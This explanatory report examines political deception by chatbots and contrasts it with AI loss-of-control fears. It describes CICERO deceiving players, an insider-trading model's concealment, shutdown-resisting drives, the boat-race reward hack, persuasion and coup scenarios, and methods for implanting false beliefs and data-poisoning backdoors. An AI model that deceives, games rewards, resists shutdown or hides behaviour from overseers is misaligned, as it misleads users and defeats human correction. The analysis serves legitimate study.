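# Could AI control what people believe by deceiving them, and how does that fear relate to the fear of AI autonomy?

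## What is the fear, and when does a false answer count as deception?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek let people type questions to a large language model, a computer program that produces text piece by piece. People ask them about elections, wars and history, and a small number of companies decide how the most popular ones answer. This has led to a political fear that owners or governments will use chatbots to spread falsehoods, and that the answers will gradually determine what people believe is real. Deception also matters to an older fear about AI, that machines will pursue their own aims and escape human control.

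David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, described the political fear on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an episode posted on November 3, 2025 (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). He said that the phrase "woke AI" trivialised the problem and that the right word was "Orwellian". He meant AI that lies, distorts answers and "rewrites history in real time" for the people in power, according to DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. He called this the biggest risk of AI. Miller's Book Review's *What Orwell's '1984' Reveals About the Threat of AI* quotes him as saying, "It's not The Terminator, it's 1984."

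The machines in the *Terminator* films make war on humanity, while the ruling party in George Orwell's novel alters every written record until no evidence against its version of events survives. A chatbot would make some of the party's work easier. Altering an archive requires clerks, and someone may have kept an old copy of the newspaper. A chatbot writes each answer afresh for one reader, usually in private, and its owner can change everyone's answers at once by changing its instructions. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm behind the podcast, extends the worry to institutions. UnHerd quotes him on a future in which AI runs schools, health care and government and has "been programmed to lie".

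The comparison with Orwell also has a weakness. As Miller's Book Review points out, the party in the novel rules with radio, two-way televisions and 1940s office equipment, backed by torture and by children who inform on their parents. Its power comes from a monopoly on records and force. A country with courts, rival newspapers and competing chatbots would not look much like Orwell's unless AI supplied such a monopoly or made it unnecessary.

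Reuters reported in March 2026 that Sacks had left the adviser's post, and he has kept to his view since. That June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest American AI companies. Sacks answered that government-controlled AI "will curate reality", as LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'* (2026) reports. He is much more dismissive of other fears about AI. In September he told CBS that worry about AI harming people was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

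The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, but his does not require a censor. In his 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he argues that laws, money, religions and human rights exist because people tell one another stories and believe them. Those stories are made of language, which AI can now produce, so AI could reshape a society without robots or weapons. He describes several ways this might happen. Bots could argue about abortion or Ukraine with people who take them for human, and could adjust their messages while people have no chance of persuading the bots. Chatbots could form attachments with users and then exploit them. Or people could come to rely on a single AI adviser, an "oracle", and stop looking things up elsewhere. Harari says there is no sign that AI is conscious, but none of this requires consciousness, because people only have to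 respond as if someone were there.

The argument is weakest in its step from producing language to controlling belief. Preachers, advertisers and propagandists have long been skilled with language, and they have mostly counteracted one another. Harari himself predicts a future in which "AI fights AI". His evidence for the power of artificial intimacy is the case of a single engineer, Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google after claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. The point about the oracle seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on unusual eloquence. A dull but trusted adviser could mislead people who had stopped consulting anyone else.

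Harari came closer to Sacks on one point in his later Davos talk, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, and that the AI systems most countries use would be loyal to an overseas company or government, probably in the United States or China. But he also said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which is part of the fear of AI autonomy.

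### How a chatbot comes to give an answer

In an invented case, soldiers fired into a crowd in the main square of a port city forty years ago. That evening the government announced that protesters had fired first, and most newspapers printed the announcement. Twenty years later a judge went through the hospital records and the army's radio log and found that no protester had fired. The judge was right, though one political party still disputes the finding. A student now asks a chatbot whether the protesters fired first.

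The chatbot's answer starts with pre-training, in which developers give the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, but training rewards the model for matching what people have written, and plenty of that is false. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) mentions the belief that cracking one's knuckles can lead to arthritis, which models repeat because people do. The training text probably included both accounts of the shooting in the square, and it may well have contained more newspapers from that week than copies of the judge's report.

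In post-training, people or other AI models rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it towards answers that earn high ratings. This turns a program that only continues text into one that answers some questions and declines others. The model also learns what raters like, and Park and colleagues warn that the process can favour plausible and convincing answers over honest ones. If a company instructed raters to prefer the official version of the shooting, the model would tend to learn that version, whatever it had picked up in pre-training.

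When a student asks the chatbot a question, the model first receives the system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the operator. The student usually can't see these instructions, and the operator can rewrite them in minutes, with no new training. Many chatbots also search the web while answering and add the pages they find to the model's input. The answer then depends partly on whether the search returns, for example, the judge's report or a page from the defence ministry.

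The model then generates its reply with some randomness, so the student may get a different answer by asking again. The answer "Yes, the protesters fired first" could come from old newspapers in the training text, the raters' guidelines, a line in the system prompt or the ministry's page, and it would look the same in each case.

### One question, six answers

| Term | Meaning | A possible answer to the student | Evidence needed to identify it |
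|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A false statement that serves no end | "Yes, the protesters fired first." | The mistake comes and goes with the wording, similar mistakes favour no particular side, and it disappears when the model has the judge's report in its input |
| Refusal | Declining to answer | "I can't discuss this subject." | The model's answers about similar shootings elsewhere, which show whether the silence is selective |
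| Slant | A consistent tilt in which facts, arguments or sources the model offers, with or without false statements | "No, according to the judge," then four paragraphs on the protesters' stone-throwing and nothing on the dead | A count of facts and sources over many related questions, with the same tilt each time |
| Persuasion | Changing what someone believes or supports, by true or false means | "No, and the radio log ought to convince anyone who still doubts it." | Students' opinions after the conversation, compared with those of a control group |
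| Deception | Systematically causing false beliefs in someone for some end other than the truth | "Officers testified that they came under fire from the crowd." | Students come away with the false belief, the pattern recurs, and the training or the instructions favour it |
| Lie | A statement the model makes although tests show that it holds the statement to be false | "Yes, the protesters fired first." | The model relies on the judge's finding in other settings, for instance when it drafts a timeline for a lawyer |

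The error and the lie consist of the same sentence, so telling them apart requires running the model again under other conditions, not just reading the transcript. The answer in the row for deception may contain no false statement, since officers really did testify that they came under fire. It misleads by leaving out how the judge assessed their testimony, and it counts as deception only if the omission is part of a pattern that serves some end.

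These are clean cases, and real answers will often fit several rows. Persuasion depends on the effect on the student, while lying depends on whether the statement contradicts what the model holds to be true, so one answer can be both. A lie deceives only if someone believes it. Slanted answers become deception once they regularly leave students with a false picture and the slant serves someone's purpose. An answer that resembles a refusal can also be a lie. "I have no record of any shooting in that city" may sound modest, but it is a factual claim, and it is a lie if the model does have that record.

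### Two definitions of deception

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of "some outcome other than the truth". The word "systematic" rules out the occasional slip. The other outcome might be pleasing a user, imitating a body of text or winning a game. Winning was the outcome in one of their main examples, CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and tried to train to be largely honest. In one game CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, and then promised England that it would defend England there.

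Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey that is also called *AI Deception*, take their definition from the study of animal signals. A signaler sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- the receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief;
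- the belief departs from what the signaler itself believes, even if it happens to be true.

In the square example, the chatbot answers that the protesters fired first, and the student believes it and later votes against compensation for the families. The vote is reasonable given the belief, so the second condition holds. But the party that disputes the judge's finding gains from the vote, and the chatbot does not. The definition could still fit if we treat the party as the signaler and the chatbot as its instrument, or if we count what happens to the model as its gain. Chen and colleagues do mention continued use and good evaluations as benefits. Either reading is possible, but both interpret the definition loosely, since the beneficiary of political deception is usually someone other than the machine. Park and colleagues' definition covers the case as it stands.

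The third condition has an odd consequence. Suppose the model wrongly held that the protesters fired first, but gave the judge's version because it had learned that students like that version better. The student would end up with a true belief, and the answer could still count as deceptive. Park and colleagues would not count it, because no false belief results. (The survey is not quite consistent here: elsewhere it describes deception as causing false beliefs.)

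The definitions also differ on the old newspapers. Park and colleagues count imitation as deception, so a model that keeps repeating the government's announcement because its training text did would seem to count. Chen and colleagues would call that an error unless it showed three signs of strategy: the false answer becomes more likely when it brings an advantage, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. They apply the same test to "bullshit", output produced without regard for the truth, so it isn't deception just because it happens to bring some advantage.

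Chen and colleagues seem to be right on this point. If every widely repeated mistake counts as deception, the word no longer distinguishes a chatbot with a poor archive from one that serves a ministry. The wider definition works well for politics, provided that the "outcome other than the truth" means more than copying text, and investigators can test for the three marks. The source of the deception also matters. It is intended if an owner, a government or an intruder deliberately put it into the model, and unintended if training produces it without anyone asking for it.

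### Beliefs and intentions

Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious, because both concern the effect of its signals on people. Park and colleagues ask whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human, and leave open whether AI systems have beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale of deception from animal research and gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet. The dog may have no idea what its owner thinks, and may only have learned that whining gets it let into the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, has a view of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent.

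It makes little difference to the student which of these the chatbot resembles, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to detect or repair the fault. A model that gives everybody the ministry's version in every context is like the dog, and a list of test questions will expose it. A model that gives that version only to people who seem unable to check is closer to the poker player, and might pass the same test.

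Critics object that words like "believe" and "intend" assume an explanation that the evidence doesn't yet support. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts to find language in apes, where researchers were too ready to see human traits in animal behaviour. It defines deception as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information, which makes intention part of the test. The usual evidence of intention is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. That reasoning can look damning, as when a model in a simulated trading job writes that it can't admit to using an insider tip. But the reasoning is itself generated text, and Chen and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether it reflects a genuine intention.

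One reply is to replace belief with something an experimenter can check. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Ward and colleagues to use "acceptance". In this thin sense, a system believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false. In the case of the square, a tester could ask the model to draft a legal timeline or judge which witnesses are reliable, then change the radio log in the input and see whether the work changes. If the model's work follows the log but its answer to the student does not, the tester has reason to say that the model holds the answer to be false. If nothing the model does depends on who fired first, the tester can't tell from this test what it believes.

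That answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A model may act on the judge's finding when it writes for lawyers and on the government's announcement when it writes for schools, and then it is unclear whether it holds one view. Researchers also try to infer what a model represents as true from its internal activity, but the reliability of those methods is disputed.

Park and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A model is truthful when its statements are true, and honest when its statements match its internal representations. Suppose the government had doctored every newspaper and court record before pre-training began. The model would honestly tell the student that the protesters fired first, but the government would be deceiving the student through it. This is closer to Orwell's novel than a lying model is. Sacks's description covers both cases, but they need different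 remedies. A model that lies still holds the truth in some form, and a good enough test might reveal it. A model trained on the doctored archive doesn't contain the truth, so the student would need a copy of the radio log that the government had missed.

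## How does this fear differ from the fear that AI escapes human control?

The chatbot that misled the student about the port city had no plan of its own, wherever its false answer came from, and its owner could have corrected it at any time. People who fear AI autonomy worry instead about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

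### The argument for loss of control

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 talk to AI researchers. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), later set out the reasoning more carefully. The argument comes down to four premises:

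1. Some AI systems will pursue goals by planning and acting in the world, and they will become better at it than people are.
2. Some of their goals will differ from what people want.
3. For almost any goal, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the goal unchanged and to gather resources.
4. A system that outmatches its overseers will manage to do these things against their wishes.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next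 Wednesday. That may well be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. A machine could likewise plan superbly without whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, if there are any.

This makes a mismatch of goals possible, but not necessarily likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. The main reason to think a mismatch is likely is that it's hard to specify what people want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program found a place where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. It crashed into other boats and set its own on fire, but still scored more than it would have by following the course.

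Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. That seems less convincing for language models, which learn a lot about human values in pre-training. But a model can represent what people value without pursuing it, and post-training still rewards it for getting high ratings.

The premise about survival has the simplest logic. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that a machine with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't play when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. According to *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a summary of his book *Human Compatible*, the surest way for the robot to stay on is to disable its off-switch. Bostrom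 adds other means that serve almost any goal: preserving that goal, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal might not limit their use. A machine meant to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as this had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Omohundro claims that self-improving systems will tend towards perfectly consistent preferences, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Bostrom replies that an agent has little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. He also says that the argument for survival requires a goal that extends into the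 future, and that an agent may not bother to gather resources if they are hard to acquire or if strong rivals already hold them. So the argument has little force for a chatbot that answers one question and stops, and much more for an agent that manages a company's computers for a year. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligent machine will want, but not about how it will pursue it. It is fair to ask how we can know so much about what such a machine will do if we know nothing about its goals.

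The conclusion is also conditional, because *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Russell has proposed doing so by building a machine to satisfy human preferences but leaving it uncertain what those preferences are. If a person tries to switch the machine off, it then has evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and so a reason to allow the shutdown. Omohundro was pessimistic about simpler barriers, arguing that a system with a reason to get past a restriction will treat it as another problem to solve.

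### The argument from intended deception

The political fear has premises too, though the people who hold it seldom list them:

1. Large numbers of people rely on a few chatbots for facts about politics and history.
2. Someone with power over one of those chatbots wants the public to believe something false.
3. That person can make the chatbot give the false version.
4. Most readers believe it, because they don't check or have nowhere to check.

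The chatbot in this argument has no goals of its own and no reason to protect itself. It only needs to write a plausible paragraph for someone who trusts it, which chatbots have been able to do for years. Loss of control, by contrast, depends on abilities that AI systems have so far shown only in part.

Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, also affects the two arguments differently. Successful alignment would remove the mismatch of goals on which the fear of autonomy depends, but it would not stop a dishonest owner and might help one. A perfectly obedient model would repeat the ministry's version every time, whereas a badly controlled one would sometimes reveal the judge's finding despite the ministry's instructions. Russell's proposal also leaves this problem open, because someone has to decide whether the machine should satisfy the student's preferences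 or the ministry's.

The political danger depends on fewer assumptions about machines than loss of control does, but on more assumptions about people, so it isn't necessarily the more likely of the two. It requires an owner or official who is willing to deceive, and a public with few other sources or little inclination to use them. A careful company in a well-governed country could still lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm.

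The harms also differ in how easily people could undo them. If a newspaper prints the radio log, the student can change her mind, and voters can remove the government that ordered the lie. Loss of control, by definition, can't be corrected. To defend his view that political deception is the biggest risk of AI, Sacks would therefore have to argue either that it is much more probable than loss of control or that it could become just as hard to reverse. Deception would be that hard to reverse only if the deceiver had something close to the monopoly on information held by Orwell's ruling party.

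### Four sources of the same lie

The student may read the same false sentence in each of the following cases.

| Case | Whose aim it serves | Ability it takes | How it would show | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner or government orders the deception | The owner's or the government's | Fluent writing and obedience | False answers cluster on subjects that matter to the owner, and rival chatbots answer differently | Published instructions, outside testing, competing chatbots, legal liability |
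| An outsider tampers with the model | The outsider's, against the interests of owner and users | Fluent writing from the model; access to its training data, files or sources for the outsider | False answers on a few subjects, perhaps only after a particular phrase, which the owner cannot explain from its own records | Tighter security, checks on training data, searches for hidden behaviour |
| Training produces the deception by accident | Nobody's by design, though the model earns better ratings and the company may profit | Enough skill to learn what raters like | Answers shift with the user's apparent opinions, on all kinds of subjects | Different ratings and rewards, then new tests |
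| The AI deceives for its own ends | The AI's | Planning, a grasp of what overseers will conclude, and often the ability to recognise a test | Good behaviour under observation and different behaviour elsewhere, or no sign at all in ordinary tests | Limits on what the AI can reach, monitoring that doesn't depend on its word, a working off-switch |

A remedy that works in one case can fail in another. Competition is a good defence against a single dishonest owner, since a rival company has no reason to protect that owner's lie. It does much less against accidental flattery, because if every company trains its chatbot on user approval, every chatbot may tell a supporter of the disputing party that the judge got it wrong. Publishing the system prompt would expose an owner who wrote the lie there, but not an owner who added it in post-training or a model with a plan of its own.

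The categories are also harder to tell apart in practice. Suppose an investigator finds that a model gives honest answers in tests but hides something in use. An outsider or the owner may have put that behaviour there, or it may have emerged in training because models that hid such things scored better. All three cases would look the same from outside, and the investigator would need the training records to tell them apart. Accidental deception may also shade into deception for the AI's own ends. A model that flatters because flattery earned high ratings has no plan. But if the same training taught it to work out what each overseer wants to see, and to conceal whatever would lower its score, the difference would begin to shrink.

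### Takeover by persuasion

An AI pursuing its own ends might not need weapons or stolen computers, because people could do the work for it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered what might happen if AI made persuasion much more effective. In the discussion that followed, he described an AI that takes over the world by talking. The soldiers, engineers and financiers in this scenario are all human, and one group of people appears to have conquered the rest, but that group is carrying out the AI's plans.

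In Kokotajlo's other version, the AI has no plans. Members of a movement use a persuasion tool on themselves to become firmer believers, and they keep using and improving it. People do all the strategic thinking, and the tool only strengthens whatever creed they give it. Kokotajlo was willing to call this a takeover too, though an atypical one. As this report uses the term, it is loss of control only if an AI system made the members unable to stop. He actually expected a much milder outcome, in which persuasion and the defences against it would improve gradually, and persuasion would do moderate damage to the way societies reason together.

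Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), explain how the same persuasive power could serve either an AI's owner or the AI itself. They imagine AI systems more persuasive than 99 per cent of people. If such systems held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs would come to follow what the systems tell them. Those beliefs might then depend on the few people who run the systems, or they might drift towards whatever the systems' incentives favour, such as beliefs that make people more predictable or profitable customers. No individual would have chosen this drift, and it could happen without the AI understanding it.

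They list several advantages that an AI persuader has over a human one. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, it never tires, and it can talk to millions of people at once. They also think companies have only a partial commercial incentive to make chatbots truthful, because obvious falsehoods lose them customers but plausible ones that users never discover do not. But a machine has no body or first-hand experience to inspire trust, and many people distrust new technology. They were also unsure whether people would privately conform to a machine's opinions as they do to a group's.

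In her 2021 post *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that such persuasion might come before the planning ability that loss of control requires. A conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a system can learn from it without planning months ahead. The training signal is also cheap to collect. She calculated that at 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats in which people report their opinions afterwards.

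She nevertheless gave only a 15 per cent chance that an AI capable of getting a wary stranger to trust it over all other sources would be feasible at least a year before AI could do long-range strategic planning. She put the chance at 30 per cent for a companion or assistant that gradually shapes someone's opinions. She called these numbers "very made-up".

Barnes had good reason to doubt that any easy trick would work on everybody, because humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them. The small effects of political canvassing and short advertisements seemed to support this, though researchers have since measured shifts in opinion after single conversations with AI. She worried more about how much time people could spend with an AI. Friends and partners probably influence people more than any advertisement does, and an AI companion could provide as many hours of attention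 as a partner.

Overall, she guessed that persuasion, apart from alignment failure, was about a tenth as dangerous as alignment failure. But she also expected almost all catastrophes caused by misaligned AI to involve some deception, and perhaps a quarter to involve persuasion across a whole society. This overlap matters more than the ranking, because work on detecting manipulation would help against both dangers.

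Her case depended on a period of years in which AI could persuade people well but could not yet pursue long plans. She conceded that this period might be short. Once an AI could plan better than people, she thought, the danger to focus on would be its pursuit of power, and manipulation would be only one way of getting it.

### Seizing power with loyal machines

The fears meet again when powerful AI obeys the wrong people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on others. An army needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ministry needs clerks, who may leak information or resign. This dependence spreads power through a society, whatever its constitution says. AI that could replace soldiers and clerks would end that dependence and also remove witnesses. In the port city, the judge relied on records that doctors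 and soldiers had made, and machines controlled by one person might not have left any.

They describe how leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. In one of their scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for which to obey when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would then carry out illegal orders, although nobody had designed them for a coup. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for weapons design, hacking, propaganda and strategy.

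The remaining route is secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its engineering to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Eventually an army might buy robots that passed every test but still served someone else. Researchers have already built small demonstration models that hide a behaviour until certain conditions arise.

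The danger that people will use AI to seize power remains even if alignment succeeds, because the plotters could align the AI with themselves. If alignment fails, they might still win power with the help of systems that only appear obedient, then lose it to those systems, so the conspiracy would end with humans losing control of AI.

However, a coup of this kind would require more advanced technology than deception by a chatbot. Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, planning and cyber attack, and the AI's open or secret loyalties matter only once governments and armies have deployed it widely. Critics could reply that armies test equipment carefully, and that officers and judges would object to robots loyal to one person. Forethought accepts that there would be scrutiny but expects military rivalry to speed up deployment.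 It also points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The safeguards they propose don't depend on who is right about this. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders search the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but the leader would have to do so in view of people who could still object.

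A successful coup would also make political deception easier. The new rulers could use loyal AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and to replace striking workers. They would have a monopoly on force, which an ordinary chatbot company lacks.

### Overseers who receive false reports

To correct an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and decide to act. Deception can stop this process at the first step, by keeping people from noticing the problem. Even if the off-switch works, nobody will press it when every report indicates that the system is behaving well.

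The difficulty grows as AI takes on work that people can't easily check. Burtell and Woodside expect people will then have to trust how developers trained a system, or trust other AI systems to judge its statements. They also warn that rewarding honesty could backfire. A model might come to represent a convenient falsehood as true and so pass a test for lies, or its lies might become harder to find.

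When an owner uses an AI to deceive people, it can become harder to detect whether the AI has aims of its own. An owner who has secretly ordered a chatbot to favour one party has a reason to keep auditors away from its training records and instructions, which auditors would need to look for such aims. Experiments can separately test whether training a model to lie about politics also makes it less honest with its developers.

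Voters and legislators also oversee AI, though indirectly. Kokotajlo worried mainly that persuasion tools would make society reason badly, which would make it slower to notice dangers from AI and agree on a response. He argued that the date that matters most is when people lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover, which may come well before the takeover itself. Political deception by chatbots could bring that date forward even if the chatbots had no aims at all.

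### How official texts divide the risks

The European Union lists the two dangers separately. Its AI Office published the final code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The code's safety chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, companies must write scenarios of how it might come about, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also consider a wider range of harms, including harm to democratic processes.

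The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of the most capable models, not to AI systems in general. That scope suits the risk of loss of control fairly well, since dangerous abilities and aims would lie largely in the model. It suits political slant less well, because a separate company can take a sound model and write the slant into its own system prompt, which the model's developer may never see.

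The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of scientists wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks by their cause. It places influence and manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. That matches the difference between an owner who orders an AI to lie and an AI that nobody meant to build. But an AI that manipulated its overseers to stay switched on would belong under both headings. A coup carried out with obedient AI is not one of the EU's four risks. It wouldn't fit well under loss of control, because the plotters would fully control their AI, or under manipulation, because they might not need to manipulate the public.

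## How can a chatbot be made to mislead people about politics?

An owner, a government or an outsider who wants a chatbot to mislead the public can intervene at seven points, from the choice of training text to a final check on the answer. Some require access to the company's systems, but anyone with a website can intervene at one of them.

| Point of intervention | Who can use it | What it costs | How long it lasts |
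|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pre-training text | The developer, or indirectly a government that controls the press in some language | Little for a developer already training a model; years of publishing for a government | Until the developer trains a new model on different text |
| Post-training on preferred answers | The developer, or contractors who write and rate answers | A fairly small set of examples | Until further training changes it |
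| Training on invented documents | The developer, or anyone who downloads a model that its developer has released | Thousands of machine-written documents for each falsehood, and a short training run | Until further training changes it |
| Planted text that creates a hidden trigger | An insider, or an outsider whose web pages end up in the training text | A few hundred documents in experiments | Uncertain, since later training can weaken it |
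| System prompt | The operator, or an employee with access | Minutes of work | Until someone edits the instructions |
| Web pages that the chatbot reads | Anyone with a website | Anything from twenty minutes' work to a large publishing operation | As long as searches return the page |
| Filter on the finished answer | The operator, sometimes on a government's orders | A separate checking program | Until the operator switches it off |

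### Choosing what the model reads

If someone at the company removed every copy of the judge's report on the port city before pre-training, the model would learn the government's version of the shooting and little that contradicts it. A government can also influence foreign models without help from anyone at the company, because developers collect text from the web, including the government's own newspapers.

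Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six studies, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. One study found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The researchers call this result correlational, since such countries differ in many other ways. They also found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data, and when they gave models more pre-training on that text, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government, according to the summary in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). In two audits of commercial models, questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English.

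The extra training is the most persuasive evidence, because the researchers changed the text themselves and the models changed with it. It doesn't measure how much of a commercial chatbot's tilt comes from state media. Some of the tilt may also arise because people who write in Chinese hold different opinions from people who write in English, or because developers post-train the two languages differently.

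A developer can try to remove such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian-language material by topic and knew of no earlier model for which this had been done. They reasoned that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on those subjects mostly give the state's view, whatever Russians think. That seems a good reason, but a ministry could use the same kind of filter to remove dissent and leave the propaganda. An outsider would need to know what the filter had removed to tell the two uses apart.

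### Teaching preferred answers

An owner who uses post-training doesn't need an example for every question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reviews earlier research which found that even a small amount of ideologically biased example data can shift a model's positions, including on topics the examples don't cover.

This saves the owner work but makes the method imprecise. A company that wants to change the model's answer about one massacre may end up with a model that is more favorable to the army in general, which gives investigators more to find. The model may also still contain the judge's finding from pre-training, so its answer to the student would be a lie that tests might expose.

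### Training on invented documents

An owner could avoid that weakness by changing what the model treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply false facts can be implanted in a model. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They then had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on them, usually with one false fact at a time.

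The false claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, which the model had no way to identify as false. Another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which contradicts basic physics.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model would do more than repeat the false fact when asked, so they ran three kinds of test:

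- They gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- They challenged it. In one version they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second AI model argued against the false fact for four turns.
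- They examined its internal activity, to see whether it represented the false fact in the way it represents true ones.

The implanted facts often passed all three tests. The models used them in their work, kept to them when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the invented documents. The absurd facts held up less well. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

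Most political falsehoods are plausible. Physics and common sense can't rule out a false account of who fired first in a city square, and if the event is obscure, little of the text the model has already been trained on will contradict that account. A famous war would probably be harder to rewrite, as would a whole national history, because that would require many falsehoods that fit together.

As with the doctored archive, the owner would then be deceiving the student through an honest model, so a test for whether the model lies could easily find nothing.

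### Planting a hidden trigger

A model can also behave normally until a particular phrase or situation sets off unwanted behaviour. Engineers call this a backdoor, and the phrase or situation a trigger. Someone can create a backdoor by secretly adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, which is a form of data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training text, which would have made larger models safer because they are trained on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed in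 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means that the text has noticeably broken down.

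The researchers also tried a trigger in post-training, which is closer to what a political plotter would want. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

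However, producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly lying about an election, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also didn't test whether a trigger from pre-training survives the post-training that a real chatbot receives. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Developers also have an advantage because they can search for the documents after the attacker has chosen them.

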